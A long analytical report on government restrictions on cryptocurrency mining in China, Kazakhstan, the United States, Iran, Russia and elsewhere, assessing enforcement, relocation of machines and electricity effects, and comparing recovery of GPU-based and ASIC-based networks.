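In November 2021, NDRC spokeswoman Meng Wei named industrial-scale mining and state-owned bodies as the main targets of the crackdown, according to *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway* (Ouyang, 2021). The NDRC would also consider punitive tariffs for miners paying household electricity prices. This was partly aimed at public institutions. *Despite ban, Bitcoin mining continues in China* (Morris, 2022) lists schools, hospitals and community centres among the recipients of subsidised power that the government planned to check.

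Officials who helped miners were at risk too. That same month, the Communist Party's discipline commission announced the expulsion of Xiao Yi, a former official in Jiangxi province. Bloomberg (2021) reports that the commission accused Xiao of abusing his power to bring in and support mining companies and of taking bribes.

In 2022, Shanghai told every company running data centres in the city to check its own sites and its customers for mining, and to sign a pledge by 25 June not to take part. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知* (2022) threatens higher electricity prices and penalties in the public credit system for firms that break the pledge. The pledge made data centre operators responsible for their tenants, so the city didn't have to inspect every rack itself.

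A higher electricity tariff hurts miners less when mining is more profitable. At the mid-July 2021 revenue rate of $279 per PH/s per day, a 30 J/TH machine could cover its power bill at up to 39 cents per kilowatt-hour, and an average 2021 machine at up to 18 cents. A surcharge of a few cents would have reduced these miners' profits without stopping them. At the late November 2026 rate of $26, even a more efficient 20 J/TH machine breaks even at 5.4 cents, so the same surcharge would shut it down. Tariffs also don't affect miners who buy power directly from a generator that isn't connected to the grid.

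There is less evidence about action against the miners themselves. In 2025, anonymous posts on X claimed that authorities had seized hundreds of thousands of machines in raids in Xinjiang. TheMinerMag reported these claims as rumours it could not confirm.

### The Xinjiang closures of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, Jack Jianping Kong, a former co-chair of Canaan who now runs the chipmaker Nano Labs, wrote on X that the network's hashrate had dropped by about 100 EH/s in a day. Kong estimated that at least 400,000 machines had shut down in China. One of Harper's industry sources also put the drop at about 100 EH/s and said the central government had started a long inspection.

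For comparison, Xinjiang and Sichuan together had only about 50 EH/s before the 2021 ban, according to The Block's *Bitcoin hashrate drops by nearly 50% following China's mining crackdown*. A loss of 100 EH/s in Xinjiang alone would also have been over two-thirds of China's estimated total.

The claim has several problems. Kong put the one-day fall at about 8%, and luck alone typically moves a single day's block count by that much. The number of machines is also inconsistent with the claimed hashrate. For 400,000 machines to produce 100 EH/s, each would need to run at 250 terahashes per second, but Harper's power estimate of 1.3 to 1.63 GW assumes the Antminer S19, which runs at roughly 100. That many S19s would produce about 40 EH/s. Some sites in Xinjiang had newer water-cooled machines, which are much faster, but if those account for the difference, the power estimate is wrong.

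The hashrate that mining pools report is a better check, because it depends far less on luck than the number of blocks does. TheEnergyMag compared the pools' figures from before and after the drop. Foundry and Luxor, two pools that mainly serve North America, had lost about 200 EH/s between them, when cold weather was causing power cuts for miners in parts of the United States. Pools of Chinese origin had lost around 100 EH/s, which may be where Kong's number came from, but these pools have customers all over the world.

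Most of that hashrate soon came back, and by 17 December the combined total was about 20 EH/s below its earlier level. A day later, SpiderPool was the only large pool still well down, also by about 20 EH/s. That figure is a reasonable estimate of the lasting loss, but SpiderPool doesn't publish where its miners are, and some may have moved to another pool.

The two sides may be describing different things. TheEnergyMag calls it plausible that some miners switched off during the inspections and quietly restarted afterwards. Harper's sources also said many had shut down voluntarily. A brief closure of 40 EH/s or more, with 20 EH/s still missing a week later, would fit most of the evidence. Philpot also estimates that China's hashrate fell by 20 EH/s, from 145 to 125, between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, but this isn't fully independent support because the estimate could have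 been adjusted in light of the same news.

Other coins may have been hit harder. The hashrate of Litecoin, a smaller cryptocurrency that needs different machines, fell by about a fifth on the same Monday and had not recovered by 18 December.

Between the first and third quarters of 2026, China lost 8% of its hashrate while the whole network lost 12%, because a low bitcoin price was pushing older machines offline everywhere. Philpot attributes China's further decline to continued enforcement in Xinjiang, but if inspectors were still closing many mines, China should have lost a larger share of its hashrate than the network did. Philpot's earlier update, for the second quarter, suggests that miners responded to the December closures by moving rather than quitting.

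### What inspectors can detect

Mining leaves several kinds of traces, and most get stronger as a site grows. An S19 draws about 3.25 kilowatts, little more than a large electric heater, but a thousand of them draw 3.25 megawatts and need their own transformer. Their load hardly varies between day and night, unlike that of an office or most factories, so a grid company can identify it from meter readings. Off the grid, there may be no meter that officials can read, though someone still has to run the generator or dam.

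Nearly all the electricity a mine uses becomes heat, so a 3-megawatt mine has to remove about 3 megawatts of heat. The fans or cooling equipment needed to do this are noticeable from outside, unlike the heat from one machine in a back room.

Network traffic is less helpful. A site's connection to a mining pool carries too little data to reveal the site's size, and it can appear to come from somewhere else. Purchases can give inspectors a lead because a large mine needs truckloads of machines, but they aren't evidence of an offence. Canaan told Reuters that developing, making and selling mining machines is legal in China.

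Inspectors' workload depends mainly on the number of mining sites. At 28.2 J/TH, China's 145 EH/s needed about 4.1 GW. That load could be spread across 41 sites of 100 megawatts, 4,100 sites of 1 megawatt, or over a million single machines in homes and workshops. A few orders to power companies can close the biggest sites, as in 2021, but finding thousands of small ones takes far more inspections, each of which removes very little hashrate.

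The authorities in Xinjiang could probably have found the mining earlier if they had wanted to, since hundreds of thousands of machines drawing more than a gigawatt are hard to miss, even in a region that covers a sixth of the country. Harper's sources traced the December inspection to operators who had been advertising their mines on social media. If that is right, the authorities acted because the mining had become embarrassing.

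### Whether the ban worked

People who think the ban failed can point out that four years later, China was the world's third-largest mining country, with about twice the hashrate it had before the ban. New miners were still entering the business. Liu Honglin, founder of the Man Kun law firm, told Reuters that the government would probably loosen its policy over time because it "simply cannot stop such activities completely".

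Hashrate is a poor measure of whether the ban met the government's aims, however. The September 2021 notice objected to mining's energy use, its carbon emissions and its small contribution to the economy. The ban looks more successful when measured by electricity use. Chinese mining used about 2.5 GW in January 2022, less than half the pre-ban level, and about 4.1 GW at its late-2025 high. If China had held 46% of the network in late 2025, its miners would have had about 470 EH/s and needed 13 GW. That comparison overstates the ban's effect, because China's share was already falling quickly before it, but the ban probably explains some of the difference.

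Huanqiu's article argues that power should go to the real economy, where shortages reduce output and jobs. Mining on surplus power that can't leave Xinjiang takes little from factories in other provinces, so it undermines this aim less than the same amount of mining in Shanghai would. It can still add to emissions if the surplus comes from coal.

The government had financial aims too. The People's Bank of China's *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading* links cryptocurrency trading to gambling, fraud, illegal fundraising and money laundering. We can't tell from mining data whether these activities declined.

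A ban can remove large sites without ending mining, and this is roughly what happened in China in the first months. Openly run mines closed within weeks, while smaller and better hidden ones kept operating. The later growth in Xinjiang weakens the case for the ban more, because it suggests that large sites came back once local officials stopped closing them. The ban kept Chinese mining well below what it might have been, but the electricity saved relative to the pre-ban level fell from about 3.2 GW in early 2022 to 1.6 GW in late 2025.

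## What happened when receiving places restricted mining too

Miners who left China in 2021 soon faced restrictions elsewhere. Kazakhstan probably received more of them than any country except the United States, but it began rationing their electricity within four months and cut it off in January 2022. Governments have since tried seasonal bans, regional bans and freezes on new mines.

### Why miners chose Kazakhstan

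Kazakhstan borders Xinjiang, so owners could send their machines by truck. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (Estecahandy, 2023), which draws on three months of interviews in the country, traces its industrial mining to 2017, when the coal-rich north had surplus power. The company Genesis developed up to 280 megawatts there. Enegix, another company, had just built a 180-megawatt mine when China's crackdown began, and its head of sales then got dozens of calls a day from China. Mining had been legal since 2020, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakh Government Calls for Increased Regulation of Crypto Mining Industry*, and Blockworks reports that the government had offered miners subsidies and tax incentives.

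BitFuFu, a company that rents out mining capacity, shipped 80,000 machines from China to Kazakhstan in 2021, according to Forkast's *Crypto mining's Great Migration continues*. Kazakhstan's hashrate peaked at 27.31 EH/s that October. Mining at that rate took about 1.7 GW at the average efficiency of 2021 machines, or 9% of the country's available generating capacity.

### The power shortage of late 2021

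Kazakhstan's electricity use had been growing by 1 to 2% a year, but in the first ten months of 2021 it was 8% higher than a year earlier. The full-year increase was 6.1%, according to KOREM's *Kazakhstan's Energy Minister Discusses Crypto-Mining and Its Impact on the Power System*, and the minister attributed it mainly to mining. Recovery from the pandemic probably explains little of the increase, because consumption still grew by 2% in 2020, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA).

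According to figures that Estecahandy cites from KEGOC, Kazakhstan's national grid operator, power demand was 1.5 GW higher than the previous year. In theory, the grid had enough capacity to meet the increase. The IEA reports that demand peaked at 15 GW in November 2019 and that the country had 20.1 GW of available capacity at the start of 2021.

Much of this margin was unusable. About 2.7 GW of the capacity was in the west, whose grid has no link to the rest of the country. Most of the main power stations were over 40 years old and broke down often. The populous south had only 3.3 GW of capacity and relied on long lines from the north that couldn't carry enough power. Electricity use grew by 11.6% in the south, twice as fast as in the north.

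Forkast reported that failures at three power stations on 14 October 2021 cut Kazakhstan's generating capacity by more than 1,000 megawatts, and that the grid operator, KEGOC, began rationing electricity. Mining had left the system with less spare capacity to absorb such failures. The World Energy Council's *World Energy Issues Monitor 2022 Kazakhstan commentary* (2022) says the growth in demand, mostly from mining, brought the country close to a deficit that planners had not expected before 2025. Electricity imports from Russia rose by 44% in 2021, to 1,788 GWh.

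Officials mostly blamed unregistered miners. Deputy Energy Minister Murat Zhurebekov said that 50 mining companies had registered and that the rest, working "in the shadows", had caused the power deficit, according to The Diplomat's *Kazakhstan’s Power Shortages* (2021). Data Center Dynamics reports a ministry claim that illegal miners drew as much as 1.2 GW. That would be around 70% of the 1.7 GW that the October hashrate implies.

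In October 2021, Kazakhstan's government proposed its first limit, a cap on new mines of 100 megawatts nationwide and 1 megawatt per site. The national cap was about 6% of the power miners were already using. Electricity rationing did more to stop existing mines. A local consultant quoted in The Block's *Following energy shortage, Kazakhstan is reining in 2021's stampede of crypto miners* said all the large centres had been off for about a month before they began to restart. Even so, on 4 January 2022 the mining-machine maker Canaan announced it was adding 10,000 machines in the country.

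### The internet shutdown and the power cut

That same week, the government shut down the internet during unrest in which more than 230 people died. Miners can't reach their pools without a connection, so the shutdown provides a way to check Cambridge's map without relying on IP addresses. Hashrate at major pools fell by about 14% in two days, according to BusinessLIVE's *Kazakhstan crackdown has outsize effect on bitcoin mining* (2022). bne IntelliNews' *Internet blackouts amid Kazakhstan crisis ‘knock 13.4% off Bitcoin hashrate’* (2022) reports that the whole network's hashrate fell from 205 to 177 EH/s. Luck affects such short-term figures, but both declines are close to the 13.22% share that Cambridge gives Kazakhstan for that month.

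Two weeks later, miners lost their electricity through an order to power suppliers, as had happened in China. *Kazakh Crypto Miners Cut Off From Electricity Supply Until End of January* (Gkritsi, 2022) reports that on Friday, 21 January, KEGOC told 196 power companies it was cancelling all planned supply to miners from Monday until the end of the month.

On the Tuesday, a blackout hit southern Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan. Mining had strained the power system, but it probably didn't trigger this failure. Estecahandy calls the blackout the culmination of months of excessive demand, but the IEA's account starts with a short circuit that knocked out 1,500 megawatts of generation, and by then the registered miners should have been shut off for a day.

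Many miners may have ignored the cut-off. Cambridge's average for January was still 24.79 EH/s. If every miner had been offline for the week without internet and the eight days without power, the other 16 days would have had to average about 48 EH/s, far above the October peak. Cambridge's method may smooth over short interruptions. Unregistered mines also probably stayed on, because suppliers could only disconnect customers they knew to be mining.

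### Registration and raids

Registration made a miner easier to shut down. One owner of small mines told Estecahandy that she declared them in 2021 so she could pay the required electricity rate. Police and power company staff then came to close the mines. An officer laughed and said they had found her because she had registered. Undeclared mines owned by people she knew kept running.

After the blackout, the government also acted against undeclared mines. In February 2022, officials shut 13 sites with a combined capacity of 202 megawatts. By mid-March, the country's financial monitoring agency had announced the closure of 106 mines, 55 of which had stopped voluntarily. Some belonged to companies linked to relatives and associates of former president Nursultan Nazarbayev, including his brother. Estecahandy sees the campaign partly as a way for Nazarbayev's successor to weaken this group,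 so concerns about the grid may not fully explain its timing and targets.

The agency said the closures had cut consumption by 600 megawatt-hours a day, which is a constant load of only 25 megawatts. The 13 sites from February alone could have used about 4,800 megawatt-hours a day. Either most of the mines were already off or the agency confused its units, so the figure is not a reliable measure of how much mining the raids stopped.

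### Kazakhstan's fall to 2% of the network

A tax of 1 tenge per kilowatt-hour, about a quarter of a US cent, was due to start in January 2022. At mid-July 2021 rates, it would have taken a little over 1% of an average machine's revenue. The tax gave owners much less reason to leave than the loss of power did.

Since April 2023, a mine in Kazakhstan has needed one licence for its site and another for its machines, and it must be away from residential areas. At least 55% of the coins have to pass through services at the Astana International Financial Centre, a zone with its own commercial law, where the state can trace and tax them. Estecahandy also describes a requirement to buy electricity from abroad, which in practice means Russia. Even before these rules, fewer than half of the 330 registered mining companies were operating.

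Philpot estimates that Kazakhstan had about 21 EH/s in the third quarter of 2025, or roughly 2.3% of the network. That hashrate was only slightly below Cambridge's figure for January 2022, so most of the fall in Kazakhstan's share came from growth elsewhere.

Electricity use probably fell much more. At the 28.2 J/TH efficiency found in Cambridge's survey, 21 EH/s needs about 0.6 GW, compared with 1.6 GW in January 2022. If Kazakhstan had kept its 13.22% share, it would have had about 120 EH/s in late 2025 and needed 3.4 GW. Its grid could hardly have supplied that much, since it had struggled with half that load.

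By the third quarter of 2026, Kazakhstan's hashrate had fallen to 15 EH/s and the country had dropped out of the top ten. The government is now inviting large miners back. According to *Kazakhstan Turns to Strategic Mining to Boost Crypto Reserves* (Kemelova, 2026), rules in force since 28 July 2026 let a miner buy power at a regulated price in return for part of its coins. The power comes from a 300-megawatt quota at a single coal plant. The miner must own a site of at least 150 megawatts, so the quota could fully supply at most two such sites. With machines that use 20 J/TH, 300 megawatts would support 15 EH/s, enough to double the country's hashrate.

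### Where Kazakhstan's machines went

The head of a Kazakh industry association told Forkast that around nine companies began moving equipment out of the country in January 2022. About 30% of legally operated equipment eventually left, according to Data Center Dynamics. That share excludes illegal mines, and there is no comparable count of where the equipment went.

North America was the best-documented destination. BitFuFu switched off machines in Kazakhstan, left them there and set up new ones in the United States, according to CoinDesk's *Miners Look Away From Kazakhstan for Growth Opportunities* (2021). In January 2022, BitFuFu announced that it was moving its customers' rented capacity to North America. For those customers, the mining moved even though at least some of the machines stayed in Kazakhstan.

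Other firms had more trouble. Didar Bekbauov, co-founder of the Kazakh miner Xive, visited the United States in January 2022 to look for partners but still had no site when he returned. A former executive of the mining pool Poolin warned of strong competition among American miners and a shortage of electrical equipment for new sites. He thought some miners would go to Russia instead. BIT Mining abandoned its planned 100-megawatt site in Kazakhstan in 2022.

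### Why hosts turn against miners

Mining can raise electricity prices for everyone nearby. *When Cryptomining Comes to Town* (Benetton, Compiani and Morse, 2023) estimates that it added $204 million a year to household electricity bills in upstate New York and $92 million a year to small businesses' bills.

The state's wholesale electricity price depends on the most expensive power station needed to meet demand. When miners use more power, more expensive stations have to run, and other customers pay more too. To separate this effect from other causes of high prices, the economists use changes in the price of bitcoin, which affect how much power miners want but should have little direct effect on households. They estimate that a 10% rise in the price of power lowers household use by only 1.7% and small-business use by only 0.7%. They then compare bills at the estimated prices with and without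 mining.

An earlier draft, *When cryptomining comes to town* (2022), gave slightly lower totals of $189 million a year for households (an average of $82 each) and $90 million for small businesses (an average of $164 each). Local governments collected almost $40 million more in tax, about 15% of what their residents lost.

The totals depend on the bitcoin price being unrelated to other causes of high electricity prices. This condition is hard to meet because bitcoin peaked in the winter of 2017–18, when unusually cold weather was also raising demand for heating in northern New York. If the calculation doesn't fully separate the effects of mining from those of the weather, the totals include some costs that the cold caused.

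Where the state fixes electricity prices, miners cause shortages instead of higher bills. The study's Chinese data suggest that local wages fell by 7.4% and business investment by 8.2% after miners arrived in a city. Kazakhstan also caps prices, which helps explain why it rationed power. An American city could instead make miners pay more.

Few local people gain enough from the mines to defend them. In Plattsburgh, New York, a plastics manufacturer employed about 450 people and used 5 megawatts. Coinmint, the city's largest miner, used more power but had fewer than ten employees, according to former mayor Colin Read.

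### Limits on new mines

Plattsburgh, New York, had a fixed allowance of 120 megawatts of cheap hydropower, which it sold to industry for 1.9 cents per kilowatt-hour. In the cold winter of 2017–18, miners and electric heating used up the allowance, and the city had to buy expensive power on the open market. In March 2018 the council adopted an 18-month moratorium on new commercial mines. It lifted the moratorium seven months early, after introducing a tariff that charged miners for the extra power purchases. CoinDesk's *After Short-Lived Ban, City in Upstate NY Is Still Reckoning With Crypto* reports that Coinmint fought the tariff's million-dollar deposit in court and moved most of its computing to Massena, also in New York. It reportedly runs 80 megawatts there in a former aluminium smelter, although industrial power costs more than in Plattsburgh. The tariff, rather than the moratorium,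 seems to have prompted the move. A smaller miner, Zafra, accepted the rules and expanded.

**New York State, 2022.** In early 2022, state lawmakers were considering a three-year moratorium on mines in former power plants. The law Governor Kathy Hochul signed that November stopped new air permits for two years for fossil-fuel plants that supply mines directly. It did not restrict mines that used grid power. New York had about 7 EH/s at the end of 2021, or nearly 4% of the network, but the law affected only future projects of one kind. Its effect is too small to pick out in national hashrate data.

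Ethiopia stopped issuing new power permits to miners in mid-2025 because its grid was running short of capacity. Its hashrate still rose from 17 EH/s in the third quarter of 2025 to 27.5 EH/s in the first quarter of 2026, as developers finished sites that already had approval, according to Philpot. It then fell to 23 EH/s while low profits were shrinking the whole network. The freeze therefore took at least six months to stop growth, and it isn't clear that the freeze caused any of the later fall. Norway also turned against new mines in 2025, and its hashrate has stayed at about 16 EH/s.

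### Bans on running mines

**Iran, 2021–22.** After summer blackouts, Iran banned mining from 26 May to 22 September 2021, and it shut down licensed miners again from late December until early March. Cambridge's map showed 3.75 EH/s in Iran in August, during the first ban, and only 0.23 EH/s in January, during the second, though the drop may be exaggerated because some miners hid their locations. Iran's hashrate later recovered to about 9 EH/s, before American and Israeli strikes on energy infrastructure in February 2026 cut it to about 2 EH/s. A seasonal ban gives owners little reason to leave, because moving can take longer than the ban itself. The summer ban lasted 119 days, and Bit Digital needed 149 days to get its last machines from China to North America.

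Kosovo banned all mining on 4 January 2022, during a winter power shortage, and police began seizing machines within days. It had too few miners to noticeably affect the network. The case shows how abruptly a small electricity importer can act, but it is not useful for measuring relocation.

Russia bans mining region by region. The first ban, covering six North Caucasus republics and four partly occupied Ukrainian regions, runs from 1 January 2025 to 15 March 2031, according to Москва 24's *Криптомайнинг в Московском регионе предложили запретить с 1 июля* (2026). Российская газета's *С 15 августа запрет на майнинг начнет действовать еще в трех* (2026) lists later bans in southern Irkutsk (April 2025), Buryatia and Zabaykalsky (April 2026), and Moscow, its surrounding region and parts of Kursk (15 August 2026). Russia's hashrate still grew from 125 EH/s at the end of 2024 to 175 EH/s in early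 2026, slightly faster than the network's. It has since fallen to 162 EH/s, a smaller percentage drop than the network's.

The bans may have moved mining within Russia. Сергеева (2026) reports in *Число майнинговых ферм в России выросло на 8%* that the number of mining farms rose by 8% between late July and September 2026, with the fastest growth in Krasnodar. Krasnodar borders one of the banned republics, but a count of farms doesn't show how large they are or where their machines came from. In October 2026, prosecutors in Irkutsk said their region still attracted miners despite the bans, according to the local news agency SIA.

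On 7 May 2026, Venezuela reaffirmed a nationwide mining ban when electricity demand was at a nine-year high. The country's estimated hashrate then rose from 5 to 6 EH/s, though a change that small is within the likely error of such an estimate. Philpot cites a specialist on Venezuela who says that the state runs most of the mining, using power that the grid can't deliver elsewhere, while police pursue private miners on residential lines. If so, the ban protects households' supply and leaves most mining alone.

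The table includes China's 2021 ban for comparison. Shares are for the time of the restriction.

| Place | What the rule stopped | Notice | Enforcement lever | Share of network | Observed movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2021 | Running and new mines | Days to weeks | Orders to power suppliers | 44–46% | About half the network went offline; many machines moved abroad |
| Plattsburgh, 2018 | New mines | About two months of debate | City permits, then a tariff | Very small | Largest miner moved most of its computing within the state |
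| Kazakhstan, 2022 | Running mines | Three days | Orders to power suppliers, then raids | 13% | About 30% of legal equipment left |
| Iran, 2021–22 | Running mines, for part of the year | Little or none | Power cuts | 3% in August 2021 | Hashrate almost vanished, then returned |
| Kosovo, 2022 | Running and new mines | None | Police seizures | Negligible | No reliable measure |
| New York State, 2022 | New mines at fossil-fuel plants | Months of debate | Air permits | Under 4% | Too small to detect |
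| Russian regions, 2025–26 | Running and new mines | Two weeks in Moscow | Regional prohibitions | 16–17% for all of Russia | National hashrate grew; some mining may have moved between regions |
| Ethiopia, 2025 | New mines | Unclear | Power permits | 2% | Growth continued for at least six months |
| Venezuela, 2026 | Mostly private mines | Ban already existed | Crackdown on residential power use | 0.5% | No clear change |

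The rules for new mines gave existing operators little reason to leave. The bans that covered existing mines had larger effects, but only where authorities could identify the mines and cut their power. The number of displaced machines also matters, because those from a region with 1% of the network can fit into spare space at existing sites elsewhere, while China shut down too many machines for that.

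### Spare grid capacity

A mine runs all year, so a place can safely offer it only the power left over when other demand peaks. Plattsburgh's residents used less than half their allowance in summer, but the city ran short in winter. Kazakhstan's demand also peaks in winter, and its shortage got worse from October to January. Annual electricity surpluses therefore overstate how much computing either place could host.

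The size of the grid also matters. Over a full year, Kazakhstan's 1.7 GW of mining would have used electricity equal to about 14% of the country's 2020 supply. The United States gained more mining, needing perhaps 2.6 to 2.9 GW, but that was only about 0.6% of its annual consumption of roughly 4,000 terawatt-hours. American towns could still run short, as Plattsburgh did, but miners could try many other places in the country.

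New electricity supply takes much longer to arrive than new demand. Kazakhstan's share of the network more than doubled in four months. Government auctions for flexible power stations in December 2021 produced two projects totaling 550 megawatts, a third of what the mines needed, and developers still had to build them. Officials facing a shortage that winter could only import more power or disconnect customers, and miners were the easiest to give up.

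Some places attract miners with power that is later sold to other buyers. Philpot quotes Kaan Farahani of Luxor, who says that much of the recent growth in newer mining countries came from subsidised or surplus power "finding a temporary home". Pakistan's hashrate, for example, fell from about 4 to 2.5 EH/s in 2026. Farahani expects growth to last only where energy stays cheap.

### Moving more than once

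Kazakhstan's boom was short, but an owner with idle machines could still profit from moving them there. A machine that started on 1 July 2021 could have run for about 170 days before the January power cut, allowing for a month of rationing and the week without internet. At the mid-July rate for an average machine in Bit Digital's fleet, and with power at 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would have earned about $2,200 after electricity. Even expensive air freight from China to North America cost only $130 to $260 per machine. Hosting fees and weaker bitcoin prices would lower the profit, but an owner could justify the move without expecting years of stability.

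Site developers need much more time to earn back their investment. At Bitmain's price for North America, a new site cost about $1,200 per machine, and the buildings and transformers are hard to move. Bans in quick succession therefore hurt developers more than machine owners, and should make developers less willing to build in the next country with cheap power but an uncertain government. An employee of a Western mining company told Estecahandy that the firm would never return to Kazakhstan after a violent closure in late 2021.

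A second move, like the first, is easier for companies that can raise money. BitFuFu could equip new American sites without waiting for its old machines, and it announced plans for a Nasdaq listing in the same month as Kazakhstan's power cut. Xive had machines and experience but no site abroad. Firms in Xive's position have to wait, sell or keep mining illegally, so some hardware stays behind when better-funded companies leave.

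## Whether general-purpose chips recover faster than mining machines

AI developers mostly use GPUs and similar chips, which are easier to resell and reuse than Bitcoin ASICs, so their owners might respond differently to a shutdown. After China's 2021 ban, the hashrate of Ethereum's GPU miners fell less than Bitcoin's and returned to its old level sooner, but this was probably because less of it was in China. A clearer advantage of GPUs is that their owners can switch them to other work within hours.

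### Ethereum and Bitcoin after the Chinese ban

The Chinese authorities' orders also shut down Ethereum mines, according to The Block's *Bitcoin, Ethereum hash rates start recovering as Chinese miners redeploy overseas* (2021). Some of these mines used ASICs built for Ethereum, so comparing Ethereum with Bitcoin isn't purely a comparison of GPUs with ASICs.

Ju and colleagues report that Ethereum's hashrate fell by 25.8%, about half of Bitcoin's 51.1% drop. Ethereum's hashrate is given in terahashes per second (TH/s). The two networks compute different kinds of hashes, so only percentage changes are comparable. The table uses seven-day averages, and its Ethereum figures come from The Block's *Ethereum's hash rate rebounds to new highs during NFT summer*.

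| | Bitcoin | Ethereum |
|---|---|---|
| Peak in May 2021 | 179 EH/s | about 600 TH/s |
| Low in summer 2021 | 85 EH/s | 465 TH/s |
| Late August 2021 | about 128 EH/s | just over 600 TH/s |
| Share of the loss regained by late August | 45% | 100% |
| Hashrate regained, as a share of the May peak | 24% | 23% |

By late August, the Ethereum and Bitcoin networks had regained almost the same amount relative to their size in May. This made up Ethereum's whole loss but less than half of Bitcoin's, because Ethereum had lost less.

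Some of Ethereum's recovery also came from new miners. CoinDesk's *Ethereum Hashrate Reaches All-Time High* (2021) reports that the network's daily hashrate set a record on 12 September, partly because trade in digital collectibles had raised the fees miners earned. Some Chinese owners had sold their GPUs second-hand, and the buyers may or may not have mined with them.

The reason Ethereum lost less is uncertain. Neumueller suggests in *Blockchain sustainability beyond Bitcoin* that less of its mining was in China. Chinese GPU owners might also have found it easier to hide or restart their machines, but there is no map of Ethereum mining that could distinguish between these explanations.

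### Concentration as a measure of recovery

Ju and colleagues argue that flexible hardware helps a network recover from a shock. Only large, well-funded firms can afford to ship ASICs abroad and wait for a new site, so block production should end up in fewer hands. GPU owners can sell their machines, use them for something else or rent computing power from a cloud company, so more of them should survive. The study therefore compares how evenly block production was spread in the two networks, using a measure called entropy:

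entropy = sum of p × log₂(1/p)

Here p is each producer's share of the day's blocks, and entropy is in bits. Four producers with 25% each give 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits. If one grows to 70% and the others shrink to 10% each, entropy falls to about 1.36 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equal-sized producers that would have the same entropy, which is 4 for the even split and about 2.6 for the uneven one.

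Bitcoin's entropy was 3.688 bits before the ban, equivalent to 12.9 equal producers. It then fell by 0.209 bits relative to Ethereum's, equivalent to a drop to 11.2 equal producers. The gap lasted more than 180 days.

The main problem is that the producers in the data are mostly mining pools. A miner can ship machines from Sichuan to Texas and stay in the same pool, or stay in Sichuan and join a different one. Entropy therefore doesn't show how much hashrate came back or where. Ju and colleagues also looked for producers that stopped winning blocks after the ban, and found about seven that seemed to have stopped permanently. Together, these producers had only 0.0147% of the network's hashrate, although the network had lost half its hashrate.

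Some pools changed a lot. Antpool and ViaBTC, both headquartered in China, grew, while the pools run by the exchanges Binance and Huobi shrank. Ju and colleagues say this supports their hypothesis, whether the consolidation was deliberate or accidental. But pools also gain and lose customers for other reasons, such as fees, and the data can't rule that out.

The timing is also a problem. From mid-May to the end of July, when miners were switching off, Bitcoin's entropy did not differ significantly from Ethereum's. From August it was 0.497 bits lower, and the largest single drop came about 180 days after the ban, when Bitcoin had already regained most of its lost hashrate. Large firms may have returned first, as the theory predicts. But entropy was falling while the network was recovering, so the 180 days don't measure how long the machines were idle.

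**Different exposure to the ban.** Bitcoin's larger loss of hashrate could itself explain the rise in concentration. Ju and colleagues try to correct for this by adding each coin's fall in hashrate to the calculation, after which the estimate barely moves, from 0.209 to 0.201 bits. But this correction can't work with only two coins. Bitcoin is both the coin with ASICs and the coin with the larger loss, so the calculation can't distinguish the two effects. It only divides the same total between them:

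0.201 + 0.032 × (0.511 − 0.258) = 0.209 bits

In this expression, 0.032 is the estimated effect of exposure, and the bracketed term is the difference between the two coins' losses. Other differences between Bitcoin and Ethereum cause the same problem. With controls for fees, transactions, block size and hashrate, one version of the estimate is 0.152 bits and statistically significant, and another is 0.109 bits and not significant.

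Bitcoin's block production probably became somewhat more concentrated than Ethereum's in the months after the ban. That is weak evidence about hardware and doesn't show that GPUs came back online sooner than mining machines.

### Hetzner's shutdown of Solana servers

Ju and colleagues also study Solana, a cryptocurrency without mining. Operators called validators put down coins as a deposit, known as stake, and take turns adding blocks, roughly in proportion to their stake. Other coin owners can assign their coins to a validator too. A validator needs a powerful server but not a specialised one, and many validators rent theirs.

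On 2 November 2022, the German cloud company Hetzner blocked Solana validators from its servers. Its terms of service already prohibited cryptocurrency activity. The Block's *1,000 Solana validators go offline as Hetzner blocks server access* reports that more than 1,000 validators and 22% of the stake went offline. Ju and colleagues put the share of stake at 19.8%.

The Solana Foundation (2023), which supports the network, says that nearly all the affected validators were running in other data centres within a few days, and that almost all the stake was back within a few weeks. Ju and colleagues estimate the recovery time from entropy, which fell by 0.291 bits and then rose by 0.006 bits a day:

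0.291 ÷ 0.006 = about 49 days

The 95% confidence interval for the daily rise implies a recovery time of about 36 to 73 days. Fitting a straight line may also make the recovery look too slow. In a separate calculation that allows for a change every ten days, Solana had regained about half of the loss from day 10 and nearly 90% from day 20, which fits the Foundation's account better.

The number of validators recovered less well than entropy did. That calculation shows about 340 fewer validators producing blocks after the shutdown, with about 250 of them still missing after a month. This is hard to reconcile with the Foundation's claim that nearly all came back. One possible explanation is that many coin owners moved their stake to validators that had never gone offline. Solana's co-founder Anatoly Yakovenko had called on them to do this, and it didn't require a new server.

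Solana recovered much faster than Bitcoin did after the Chinese ban, but it faced a far easier problem. One company had turned its customers away, and they could go to a competitor, even in the same country. They also needed very little capacity. If each server drew 1 kilowatt, 1,000 of them would need 1 megawatt, whereas the Bitcoin machines that went offline in 2021 needed roughly 5,300 megawatts. The case shows that people who rent general-purpose servers can replace them quickly when other suppliers have room, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if a government banned the activity or if the users needed a large part of the world's supply.

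### Ethereum's switch away from mining

In September 2022, Ethereum switched from mining to staked coins, a change known as the Merge. For GPU owners, this was like a worldwide ban on the most profitable use of their machines. Moving abroad would not have helped, so recovery depended on what else the machines could do where they were.

Neumueller estimates that Ethereum's power demand fell from 2.44 gigawatts to 224 kilowatts. The latest estimate, in Cambridge Judge Business School's *New report maps Ethereum's climate footprint with new precision* (2026), is 7.87 gigawatt-hours a year, or an average of about 900 kilowatts.

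George and colleagues compared hourly electricity use in the United States just before and after the switch, adjusting for weather and the calendar. They estimate that electricity use fell by 6.8 to 16.6 GW, or 1.3 to 3.2%. Ethereum can't account for all of that, because even the lower figure is nearly three times Neumueller's estimate for Ethereum mining worldwide.

George and colleagues point out that the fall in electricity use was larger in grid regions with more Ethereum nodes, the computers that run the network's software. But those regions also use more electricity, and in percentage terms the fall was about 3% in the ten regions with the most nodes and nearly 6% in the group with the fewest. The end of mining probably did reduce American electricity use, but something else, perhaps the end of the summer, must have contributed to the estimated fall.

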